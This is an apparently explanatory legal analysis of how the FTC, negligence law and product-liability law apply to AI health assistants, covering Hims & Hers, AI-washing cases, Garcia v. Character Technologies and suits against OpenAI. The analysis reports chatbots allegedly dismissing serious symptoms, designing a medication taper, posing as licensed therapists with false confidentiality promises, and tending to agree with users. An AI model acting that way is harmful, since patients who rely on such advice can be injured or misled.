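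A health mode falls under the FTC's rule because the company promotes it for health. Whether the rest of the same assistant does too is less clear. OpenAI would probably argue that Health in ChatGPT is the health record and that ChatGPT is a general product. But ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, so there is little separation between the two for a user who has connected them. For a user who has connected nothing, the answer depends on whether the "offering" is the feature or the whole assistant. The FTC's examples do not settle this, and the agency describes the test as "a fact-intensive inquiry".

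So the rule very probably covers the company in version A. In version C the woman tells her symptoms to a fictional doctor on an entertainment app, and the company can argue that its connection with health is tangential. If that argument succeeds, her only protections are Section 5 and whatever the app promised about privacy.

In version B the company works for a hospital, and the rule exempts that work because HIPAA has its own requirement to report breaches. A company that serves both hospitals and the public may have to follow both sets of rules, according to the FTC's compliance guide. If one incident exposed both groups' records, the company would have to notify its own users directly and notify the hospital about its patients.

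### What counts as a breach

Under the 2024 rule, a data breach includes a company's own disclosure of health information without the person's authorisation, as well as theft by hackers. The rule covers only "unsecured" information, which mainly means information the company has not encrypted to a federal standard. Encrypting stored data would not exempt a company that sent readable data to an advertiser.

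The FTC decided not to define authorisation precisely, and judges each disclosure by what the company told people, what they would reasonably expect and whether they had a meaningful choice. A line buried in a long privacy policy is not enough to authorise a disclosure. A medication app may send data to a cloud storage provider if it clearly tells users and its contract stops the provider from using the data for anything else. It may not send the same data to an advertising platform after promising privacy, or without telling users.

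Some misuse inside a company could also count as a breach. The FTC gives the example of a company that obtains data for one legitimate purpose and later uses it for another that the person never authorised. An AI company that trained a model on connected records after promising not to would come close to that description, even if the records never left its servers. But the FTC says only that there "may be" a breach in such a case, and the GoodRx and Premom cases both involved disclosure to outsiders.

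Once a company discovers a breach, it must notify each affected person without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It must also tell the FTC, and if the breach affects at least 500 residents of one state, it must tell the news media there. The notice has to name whoever obtained the data, if the company knows, unless naming them would create a risk.

The rule requires only notification. It does not forbid an AI company from sharing the woman's medication list without her permission, but the company would have to write to her and admit it. Few companies would choose to send that letter, so in practice the penalty for failing to notify falls on companies that share data secretly.

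### The case against Hims & Hers

The most important current case involves Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that sells prescription treatments for conditions such as hair loss, obesity and depression. The FTC sued the company on 29 July 2026, together with Utah and with Los Angeles County's lawyers acting for California. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company advertised a process that was "100% online, private, and secure" while sharing customers' health information with Meta, Snap and other advertising platforms.

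According to the complaint, customers answered 25 to 50 questions about their medical history before requesting treatment. The FTC alleges that Hims & Hers uploaded customer lists, which the platforms could match to their own accounts, and put tracking tools on its websites that reported what visitors did there. It also accuses the company of charging people for prescriptions before they could discuss them with a clinician, and of making subscriptions hard to cancel.

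On 10 November, Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin joined the suit. The number of counts rose from nine to sixteen (Rijo, 2026, *Hims & Hers faces seven states as five join FTC*). The amended complaint made public some figures missing from the July version. It alleges that Hims & Hers uploaded about 14 million customer email addresses to Meta, and that its trackers sent roughly 8 million events tied to medical treatments.

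The court has not ruled on any of these allegations. Hims & Hers calls the claims "baseless" and accuses the FTC of disregarding evidence the company supplied during an investigation of nearly three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC sues Hims & Hers over data privacy, billing practices*.

In the Hims & Hers complaint, the FTC relies on Section 5 and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, the federal law on online subscriptions that it also used against Cerebral. Neither version of the complaint charges a violation of the Health Breach Notification Rule, possibly because the company arranges care through doctors and nurse practitioners, and the rule does not apply to work that HIPAA covers.

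The subscription law requires a seller to disclose the important terms of an automatically renewing plan before it takes the customer's payment details. In its complaint against Hims & Hers, the FTC lists the sharing of health information among the terms the company should have disclosed. Violations carry civil penalties, so this argument would let the FTC seek them for undisclosed data sharing without showing that the company keeps a personal health record. The same argument could work against an AI company that sells monthly plans, even for ordinary chats that the Health Breach Notification Rule might not cover. It would not help people with free accounts, and many people who ask assistants about their health use one.

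In *FTC and States Take Action Against Hims & Hers* (2026), the law firm Venable expects the suit to be an important test of enforcers' recent privacy theories if it is litigated. It may not be, since all five earlier companies settled. A ruling for the FTC would affect far more than telehealth. IAPP's *The FTC sues Hims over pixel tracking* notes that the complaint names trackers from Google, Microsoft, TikTok, Pinterest, Reddit and others, and describes its allegations as "generally applicable".

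### How the penalties add up

A company that breaks the Health Breach Notification Rule can owe up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's compliance guide. The total depends on how the agency counts violations. One natural method is to count each person the company failed to notify.

Suppose the company in version A sends connected medication lists to an advertising platform without permission and tells nobody. The maximum penalty is $53,088 if it did this only to the woman. At that amount per user, the maximum is about $26.5 million for 500 users, $531 million for 10,000, and $53 billion for a million. These figures could be higher, because the FTC Act treats each day of a continuing failure to comply with a rule as a separate violation.

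A court would be unlikely to impose anything close to the largest figure. The FTC must first show that the company knew, or should have known, it was breaking the rule. The judge must then consider how blameworthy the company was, its record, its ability to pay and whether the penalty would put it out of business. A company could also challenge a penalty of billions of dollars as unconstitutionally excessive, particularly if users had lost no money.

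The maximum penalty still matters in negotiations, because a company with a million affected users risks far more at trial than one with 500. So far, the FTC has settled for a small fraction of the maximum. GoodRx's $1.5 million penalty equals the current maximum for about 28 people, although the FTC alleged that it had disclosed the data of more than 500. Premom's $100,000 federal penalty is less than the maximum for two people.

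## What the FTC can do about claims and bad advice

The FTC's health data cases concern what companies do with people's information. Section 5 also covers a company's claims about how well its product works, and in principle it could cover harm the product causes. The FTC has often used it against exaggerated claims about AI, but rarely against an AI product's mistakes.

### What counts as deception

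The FTC applies the same test to claims about how well a product works as it does to privacy promises. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material to their choices. The claim can be implied, so an advertisement that shows a relieved patient putting away her phone may imply medical skill without mentioning doctors. The FTC judges the overall impression, so a misleading headline is still deceptive even if the small print is accurate.

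Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the limits of this test in his *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). A car buyer needs to know the full price, he said, but does not need to know how the engine works. By the same reasoning, an AI company need not explain to the woman taking the blood thinner how its model produces a reply. But anything the company tells her about how reliable the replies are has to be accurate.

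A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. For health claims, the FTC requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which, under its 2022 guidance on health products, generally means randomised controlled trials in people. The FTC can therefore win a case without proving a claim false if the company made it without adequate evidence. The law firm DLA Piper, in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), notes that several recent AI cases rest on companies' lack of evidence for their claims.

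The more a company claims, the more evidence it needs. A company that says its assistant prevents strokes would need a trial. If a company says only that its assistant can help people understand a lab result, having doctors review sample explanations might be enough. The rule encourages companies to test their products, but also to claim less.

### Thirteen cases about what companies said

DLA Piper counted 13 FTC cases on false or unsupported AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. None of them appears to concern health advice given to consumers. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. These five are typical:

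| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv (2024) | Its AI security scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items | The scanners missed some weapons and flagged harmless items |
| IntelliVision (2024) | Its face recognition had no gender or racial bias | The company lacked evidence for this |
| Workado (2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy | The company's own tests showed 53.2% accuracy on non-academic text |
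| Air AI (2025) | Its "conversational AI" could replace customer service staff, and buyers would profit | Buyers did not earn the promised profits |
| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms (2026) | An "Active Listening" tool picked up conversations from smart devices to target advertisements | No such tool was in use, and the firms resold email lists bought from data brokers |

The FTC (2026) made the Cox orders final in August, with payments totalling $930,000.

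In each case the FTC compared a company's statements with its product. The complaint against Workado did not depend on whether its detector did harm, for example by leading an editor to accuse an honest writer. If Workado had advertised the detector's actual accuracy of 53%, the FTC probably would not have objected.

The closest the FTC has come to medical advice is an inquiry into HeHealth, whose Calmara app claimed to detect sexually transmitted infections from a photograph. In 2024, after discussions with FTC staff, HeHealth agreed to withdraw the app and its advertising claims, refund American customers whose purchases it had not fulfilled, and delete the personal information it had collected, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *AI-Powered Detection App Gets FTC Scrutiny*. The FTC did not sue. Calmara was easy to challenge because it made a specific claim that a laboratory test could check,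 and general assistants rarely make such claims.

The state of Texas brought the best-known case about the accuracy of generative AI in health care. In September 2024 it settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records, as Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI-Washing Cases* mentions. That case also concerned advertising, because Texas objected to the company's figures for how rarely its software made things up.

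### From a robot lawyer to a robot doctor

DoNotPay marketed its online legal service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of making false claims about what the service could do, in one of five actions described in LexBlog's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI-Enabled Products* (2024). The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check the output.

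DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal feature, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024). The order, which the FTC made final in early 2025, also bars DoNotPay from claiming without evidence that it can substitute for a professional service, legal or otherwise.

The same theory would work against a company that sold subscriptions to "your AI doctor". The phrase implies that the advice is about as good as a doctor's, so the FTC would ask for tests that compare the two on the questions customers ask. A high score on a medical licensing exam might not be enough, because exam questions usually supply the relevant facts, while a patient may not think to mention why she takes a blood thinner.

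The FTC would not have to show that anyone received bad advice. But the company could satisfy much of the order by dropping the slogan, and might leave the model's replies unchanged.

In version B, a hospital supplies the assistant, so the claims may come from the hospital. Many American hospitals are non-profit organisations, which the FTC Act generally does not cover. The FTC could still pursue the AI company if it gave the hospital misleading marketing material to use with patients. DLA Piper notes that the FTC accused the two smaller firms in the Cox case of giving Cox the means to deceive its customers in this way.

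### False therapists and the inquiry into companion chatbots

Version C, where a character claims to be a doctor, has a closer parallel in complaints about therapy chatbots. Gadget Review's *Meta and Character.AI Face FTC Heat Over Fake Therapy Chatbots* reports that more than 20 consumer groups complained to the FTC and state attorneys general that Meta and Character.AI let chatbots pose as licensed therapists, and that the bots promised confidentiality.

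The false promise of confidentiality may be easier to prove deceptive than the false claim to a licence. A company can argue that everyone knows a fictional therapist has no licence, but it can less easily argue that a promise about real chat logs is part of the fiction. The FTC does not appear to have sued either company over the complaint.

On 11 September 2025 the FTC opened a study by sending orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of breaking the law. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, earn money from users' engagement, and develop and approve characters. It also asked what they tell users and parents about the risks, how they enforce age limits, and how they use what people say in chats.

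The study was still under way in March 2026, when Mufarrige said it would make chatbot development more transparent "without depressing innovation in AI". The FTC does not appear to have published any findings since. Its earlier study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from the data orders in December 2020 to the report in September 2024. The chatbot study could lead to cases over products like the one in version C, but it concerns companionship and children, so an adult's question about a blood thinner falls largely outside it.

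### The July 2026 proposal on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that concerns chatbots' output more directly. It is about companies that distort their AI systems' output for undisclosed ideological reasons (FTC, 2026). In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump had told the agency to issue such a statement.

The FTC reasons that AI companies have led people, explicitly and implicitly, to expect the most accurate output the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its system towards another objective may therefore deceive them. Disclosing that objective can prevent the deception, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws to the extent that they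 require companies to deceive consumers.

The FTC excuses hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limitations, although a company can still break the law by misstating how often they occur. The proposal gives the FTC no case if the assistant tells a patient to stop taking her drug because the model confused two blood thinners, but it would apply if the company had secretly trained the model to steer patients away from expensive care.

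The effect on medical safety rules is harder to predict. Companies train assistants to withhold lethal doses and to send people with chest pain to an emergency department, even when the user wants something else. The FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that this will "often be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations", in a passage quoted by Paubox (2026), a health-care email company. Most patients probably expect a medical answer to be cautious. The law firm ZwillGen argues in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) that a model has no neutral state for developers to distort, because accuracy and safety come from the same kind of training. The express exemptions ZwillGen lists cover cybersecurity and limits on speech the First Amendment does not protect, and most medical caution fits neither.

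Caution that protects the company instead of the patient would be a harder case. Chen and colleagues suspected that the developers of the Chinese hospital chatbot attached more cautions to drugs than to tests because they feared liability. If an American company trained its assistant this way to avoid lawsuits and didn't disclose it, the practice would resemble the undisclosed steering the FTC describes. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's examples include changing outputs to avoid liability under certain state laws.

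New York's bill on chatbots that give professional advice could create that kind of pressure. A company might respond by making its assistant refuse medical questions or give vaguer answers. Users would notice the refusals but might not notice the vagueness, so only the vaguer answers fit the FTC's theory well. Laws that require a chatbot to disclose that it is software should be safe because, as Arnold & Porter points out, transparency rules can coexist with truthful disclosure to users.

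Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), they accept that the FTC can police marketing claims, billing and data practices, but argue that the First Amendment bars it from regulating what AI systems say. They warn that a future commission could use the same power to decide that a model's treatment of vaccine safety was a "suppression of accuracy". The FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements. That reply is convincing when a company has made a specific promise, but much less so when the FTC infers one from people's use of the product to get answers.

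The FTC does not appear to have adopted its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register still listed it as proposed, with no effective date, at the end of August, and Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* (2026), a trade page updated on 18 October, also described it as proposed. Even if adopted, the statement would not be a binding rule.

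### A company that promises little

Suppose the company in version A never compares its assistant with a doctor. It warns users that the assistant makes mistakes, repeats the warning beside every medical reply, and tells them to check with a clinician before changing a medicine. The woman reads the warning, stops taking her drug anyway because the reply seems to fit her chart, and has a stroke.

The FTC would struggle to find a deception here. It could argue that the company implied competence by inviting her to connect her hospital record, or that the warnings do not work. In its July proposal, the FTC states that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI outputs without checking them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). But people also rely on weather forecasts they know can be wrong,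 so a high rate of reliance does not show that the company misled anyone about the risk.

The FTC could also treat the reply itself as the deceptive claim, since it was false and she acted on it. That would make almost every factual error by a chatbot a potential violation of Section 5, and the FTC's decision to excuse hallucinations suggests it does not want to go that far.

### Could the FTC call the advice unfair?

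To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC would have to prove substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. This test does not depend on what the company promised.

The FTC has applied this test to dangerous products before. International Harvester knew that hot fuel could spray from some of its tractors when a farmer opened the tank, and in 1984 the FTC ruled that the company's failure to warn farmers properly was unfair, though not deceptive. In December 2023 the FTC applied the test to errors made by an AI system. It alleged that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition without reasonable safeguards, and that the system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

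Neither case matches the woman's situation exactly, because she chose to use the assistant and had read the warning. International Harvester's customers did not know how serious the danger was, and Rite Aid's customers did not know about the cameras.

A stroke is a substantial injury, but the FTC would also need to show how often the practice causes such harm. A low rate could be enough at this scale. If one in 100,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week were seriously injured by acting on a reply, that would be 3,000 people a week. This rate is hypothetical, and the FTC would have to establish the real one.

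The hardest question is whether the woman could reasonably have avoided the injury. She could have called her dentist, as the warning told her to. But she asked because she could not judge the answer herself, and nothing in the reply showed that it was wrong. The FTC's figure of 90% is more useful here, because it suggests that a general warning does little to make people check a particular answer. The company would say that the injury was still avoidable, because calling the dentist was an easy precaution.

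The FTC would lose on benefits if it weighed her stroke against everything people gain from the assistant, so it would do better to focus on one missing safeguard. The assistant could read in her chart that she takes a blood thinner, and the company could have trained it never to recommend stopping such a drug without first sending the patient to the prescriber. That would cost little and leave the rest of the service intact. The FTC has long made similar arguments about data security, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed, in a case against the Wyndham hotel group, that unfairness can cover poor security.

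### Why the FTC has not tried

In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of an unfair practice because one feature could produce large numbers of fake customer reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented, and in December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC reversed itself and set aside the resulting order. Mufarrige says the complaint failed to show likely injury and ignored the benefits of AI. He also objects to condemning a technology merely because someone could misuse it.

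That objection would not apply to the woman's case, since she used the assistant as its maker intended and the harm came from the reply. The demands for proof of injury and for counting benefits would still apply. Ferguson has said that for now the FTC should "limit ourselves to enforcing existing laws", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims*. Unfairness is part of existing law, so his remark does not rule out a case. But an order telling a company how its assistant must answer questions about blood thinners would look much like new regulation and would invite the free-speech objection that the advocacy groups have raised against the July proposal.

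The agency would also recover little money from such a case unless the company settled. DLA Piper explains that to obtain refunds for a violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC has to win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court. The agency told the Senate in the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that Congress could restore the quicker route that the Supreme Court closed in 2021. Refunds would mean little to the woman anyway if she used a free account.

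## Can an injured user sue?

If the woman stops her drug and has a stroke, a private suit is the only legal route likely to pay for her care. In an ordinary negligence claim, she would have to prove four things, each as more likely than not: the company owed her a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach caused her injury, and courts award damages for that kind of injury. A stroke clearly meets the last requirement, but duty is much harder to prove, and most earlier claims over bad published information failed because the plaintiffs could not establish it.

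### Why malpractice law rarely fits

A doctor's duty normally begins when the doctor accepts someone as a patient. Courts look for some sign of this, such as an appointment, an examination or an answer the doctor expected a particular person to follow. A cardiologist who talks about blood thinners at a dinner party usually owes the other guests no such duty. Judges have been reluctant to impose the duty on people who never agreed to it, because it includes following up, referring the patient when necessary and not ending care without notice. AI companies also have no equivalent profession whose practice could set their standard of care.

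Some courts have relaxed the requirement for a doctor-patient relationship. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner phoned Dinter, a hospital doctor, about admitting a patient he had never met. He allegedly said the patient did not need to be admitted, and she died of an infection three days later. Minnesota's Supreme Court let her family sue because Dinter could have foreseen that she would rely on his decision. An AI company can also foresee that users will rely on its chatbot. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which nearly a third of the American adults who used ChatGPT for health information had changed their medications because of it. But Dinter was acting as a doctor, and the court did not extend malpractice law to people without a licence.

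Scott Winters, a former pastor, has sued over advice from ChatGPT that he blames for a blood clot that nearly killed him. One of his lawyers, Matthew Bergman, says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that if ChatGPT were a physician "it would be guilty of medical malpractice", but none of the suit's eight claims is for malpractice.

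Malpractice law works better in version B, where the hospital supplies the assistant, because the hospital already owes the woman a duty as its patient. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) warns that institutions have a duty to ensure the AI tools they authorise meet the standard of care. She could therefore sue the hospital for choosing the tool carelessly or failing to supervise it, whatever a court decided about the AI company.

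### Taking on a service

American law does not generally require anyone to help a stranger, but a person who starts to help has to do it with reasonable care. As usually stated, the rule covers services that the helper should recognise as necessary for someone's safety. The helper is then liable if carelessness increases the danger, or if the other person is hurt because she relied on the help. The rule applies to free services, so it would not matter if the woman had a free account.

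A company whose assistant invites a user to connect her hospital record, reads it and tells her when to stop a drug seems to have started helping her. The company would answer that it undertook to supply software, not to manage her medicines. Courts hold helpers only to what they took on, so much depends on how the company presents the feature. A company whose agent uses her record to send medication reminders has taken on more than one whose chatbot answers a single question.

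Winters makes a claim of this type, but only against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Altman personally took over the safety work before the release of GPT-4o, the model Winters used, and cut months of testing to days. The claim concerns the model's launch, not any particular advice. If it succeeded, executives who override their own safety staff could be personally liable.

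A related rule makes people liable for physical harm when they carelessly give false information and someone reasonably relies on it. The reply to the woman fits this rule quite closely. The difficulty is showing that her reliance was reasonable, because the company will have warned her to check with a clinician.

### Publishers and wrong information

Most of the suits against OpenAI are in California, where everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others unless there is a good reason for an exception. Publishers have such an exception. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which is unrelated to the pastor's case, two people needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms they had picked. A federal appeals court in California held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the law on defective products did not apply, and that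 the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

Other courts have ruled the same way. A nursing student who injured herself with a constipation remedy from a textbook lost her case against the book's publisher in 1988. Judges worry that publishers who had to guarantee every statement would print less, and that a single error could expose them to claims from an unlimited number of readers.

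The rule has limits. In 1969 a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given them its seal of approval. Courts have also treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as instruments. The judges in the mushroom case compared these charts to a compass and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product.

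An AI company's position differs from Putnam's in two ways. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, which it bought from a British publisher, but the AI company's own model composed the reply, so the company is closer to an author. The second difference is that the assistant answered one patient from her own chart, while the encyclopedia was the same for every reader. Etkin and Joralemon also stress personalisation, and add that models tend to agree with the user.

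The law on financial advice supports treating personal answers differently. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of a stock newsletter did not have to register as an investment adviser, largely because he did not tailor his advice to any client's portfolio. The decision depended on the wording of a statute and did not involve injuries, so it is only an analogy. The company could also point out that search engines tailor their results without becoming advisers, but a search engine returns pages that others have written, while the woman received an instruction about her own prescription.

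### Breach and defective products

Even if the company owes the woman a duty, a wrong reply does not prove that the company was careless. No company can check every answer before a user sees it, so a court would examine which questions the company tested beforehand, what it found and which safeguards it left out. Winters's lawyers argue that a reasonable company would have tested GPT-4o for longer and built in hard stops for conversations about medical care. ArentFox Schiff expects plaintiffs to demand the companies' safety-testing records.

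Winters's lawyers cite OpenAI's figure of 230 million weekly health users to show that the company knew the risk, but OpenAI published that figure six months after Winters's embolism. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, which warned that users might rely on the model emotionally, is better evidence because it came out before he was hurt.

Product liability law allows a different claim. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. California has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the second, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This test suits AI cases because the company holds most of the evidence about how its model behaves. The woman could point to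 the missing referral to the prescriber, as in an unfairness case, and the company would have to explain why leaving it out was worth the risk.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff may also be able to use evidence that is not allowed in a negligence claim. In May 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant, a model that it said reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%, after more than 260 physicians reviewed over 700,000 responses. California courts generally exclude later improvements as evidence of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this exclusion does not apply to strict liability claims, so a plaintiff could use the announcement to argue that a safer design had been feasible.

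A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a prescription drug manufacturer usually has to warn only the doctor, who is expected to explain the risks to the patient. Etkin and Joralemon argue that the doctrine cannot protect an AI company that advises patients directly, since there is no doctor in between. It would probably not protect the company in version B either, as no clinician reads the reply before the woman does. Etkin and Joralemon add that courts have not yet settled which theory should apply instead.

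### The ruling against Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the most useful precedent on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of her claims go ahead, including her claims that the product was defective.

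Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas expressed in it. According to Etkin and Joralemon, the disclaimers in the company's terms of service did not change that classification.

The distinction is a problem for the woman in version A, because her complaint is about what the reply said. If she argues only that the advice was wrong, a court may see a claim about ideas, as in the mushroom case. If she argues that the company left out a safeguard that would have prevented the advice, her claim is closer to Garcia's. Conway did not object that the harm in Garcia's case came through words, as long as the alleged design defects had made the conversations possible. But a defendant could describe almost any safeguard as a restriction on what the model says.

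Conway would not yet treat the chatbot's output as speech. The companies had compared it with video games and other protected media, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She accepted, however, that Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment rights.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Other judges, including the California state judges hearing the cases against OpenAI, can adopt her reasoning but do not have to.

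Character Technologies' bankruptcy matters more than the settlement for a user in version C, because it suspends most private suits against the company. Someone injured by a character's advice before the business is sold would probably have to claim against the proceeds, since buyers at bankruptcy auctions usually acquire a business free of its earlier debts. Someone injured after the sale could sue the new owner.

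### Using licensing laws to prove negligence

An injured person cannot usually enforce a medical practice act directly, but a defendant's violation of a safety law can help prove negligence, under a doctrine called negligence per se. In California, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of event, and the plaintiff belongs to the group the law protects. The defendant then has to prove that it acted reasonably.

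Winters's lawyers apply this to California's ban on practising medicine without a licence and to AB 489, which bans AI products that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. The AB 489 claim looks weak because the law took effect in January 2026, after Winters fell ill in July 2025. The lawyers also argue that ChatGPT implied it had a licence by sounding like a doctor, which is a stretch for a law about "terms, letters, or phrases".

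The older law is more promising. California lets unlicensed people offer alternative health services on certain conditions. They must disclose that they have no licence, and they may not recommend that a client stop taking a prescribed drug. The reply to the woman in version A breaks that last condition. OpenAI might say that these rules concern human practitioners, but Winters's lawyers can point out that an unlicensed person who gave the same advice would fall outside the exemption.

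Courts have disagreed about how much the lack of a licence proves. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that a chiropractor's treatment had left her paralysed. New York's highest court held that his lack of a medical licence was not evidence of negligence, since an unlicensed person might still treat someone with proper skill. The legislature later reversed that rule, and unlicensed practice that causes an injury in New York now counts as initial evidence of negligence. Under either rule, someone suing over a chatbot first has to persuade a court that software, or the company behind it, can practise medicine.

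### Did the advice cause the injury?

The woman has to show that the reply made her stop the drug and that stopping it caused her stroke. The chat log should help with the first, because it records exactly what she asked and what the assistant answered. Patients who sue doctors over spoken advice rarely have such a record.

Proving that stopping the drug caused the stroke requires statistics, because some patients have strokes while taking their medicine correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 patients like her would have a stroke around the time of an extraction if they kept taking the drug, and 3 in 1,000 would if they stopped. Then stopping would cause two of every three strokes among those who stopped, so the chance that it caused hers would be about 67%, which meets the test of more likely than not. If the drug lowered the risk only from 3 in 1,000 to 2, the chance would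 be 33% and she would probably lose, even though the advice was dangerous. Doctors could add evidence about her own case, such as the kind of stroke and her blood test results.

She would also lose if a competent dentist would have told her the same thing. Dentists generally advise patients to keep taking blood thinners for a simple extraction, but extensive surgery can justify pausing them. If she followed bad advice but was not harmed, she would have no claim under these rules.

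### The suits against OpenAI

*Winters v. OpenAI* is the most detailed of the suits over medical advice. Winters began using GPT-4o in June 2024. That October he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT advised him to see a health-care provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test, and it offered to help with a personalized treatment plan. His lawyers say the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. He uploaded X-rays and lab results. ChatGPT allegedly told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan.

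Winters alleges that when he reported dizzy spells, ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and not to consider his condition serious until he had 8 to 10 more episodes. It drew on his religious faith to reassure him. On 13 July 2025, hours after ChatGPT dismissed tenderness in his groin, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the lungs' arteries. His doctors reportedly said that immobility had probably caused it. He survived, but says he lost his career and home.

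Winters gives two explanations for his injury that are hard to reconcile. In the complaint, his lawyers say the clots formed because he rested, as ChatGPT advised. In the press release, he says ChatGPT wrongly attributed six weeks of serious embolism symptoms to something else. If the clots were already forming, OpenAI can argue that the rest did not cause them, and Winters would need to prove that earlier treatment would have prevented his injury. A plaintiff may argue both explanations, but each needs its own medical evidence.

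The eight claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence based on the licensing laws, unfair competition and invasion of privacy. The lawyers seem to have reused some wording from earlier suits over deaths, because they claim damages under a statute for the estates of people who have died. A court would probably let them correct the mistake. Winters also wants the court to make OpenAI refuse requests for diagnosis and treatment, destroy GPT-4o, and suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. Destroying the model would make it harder for other plaintiffs to test how it behaved.

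OpenAI says ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. It also says that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. The San Francisco court has joined the case to other suits over ChatGPT in a coordinated proceeding, according to ArentFox Schiff, so an early decision there on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect many plaintiffs.

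Like Winters, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, accuses OpenAI of giving medical advice without a licence, in his case about mental health treatment. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He went into hospital in 2025, soon after he began consulting it. He will have to separate the effect of the advice from that of the condition that led him to seek it, and OpenAI is likely to emphasise that he went against a doctor who was treating him.

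In late October 2026, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who had died earlier that year sued OpenAI in a California state court. They claim that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A doctor had prescribed the medicine (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*).

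This case is the closest to the woman's in version A, since both concern advice to cut back a prescribed drug that prevents a sudden catastrophe. A tapering schedule is also harder to describe as general information than an explanation of side effects, because it sets out how much one patient should take and when. The parents may have more trouble proving causation. Missed doses raise the risk of sudden death in people with epilepsy, but some die suddenly even when they take their medicine, so a court would need evidence about how their daughter died.

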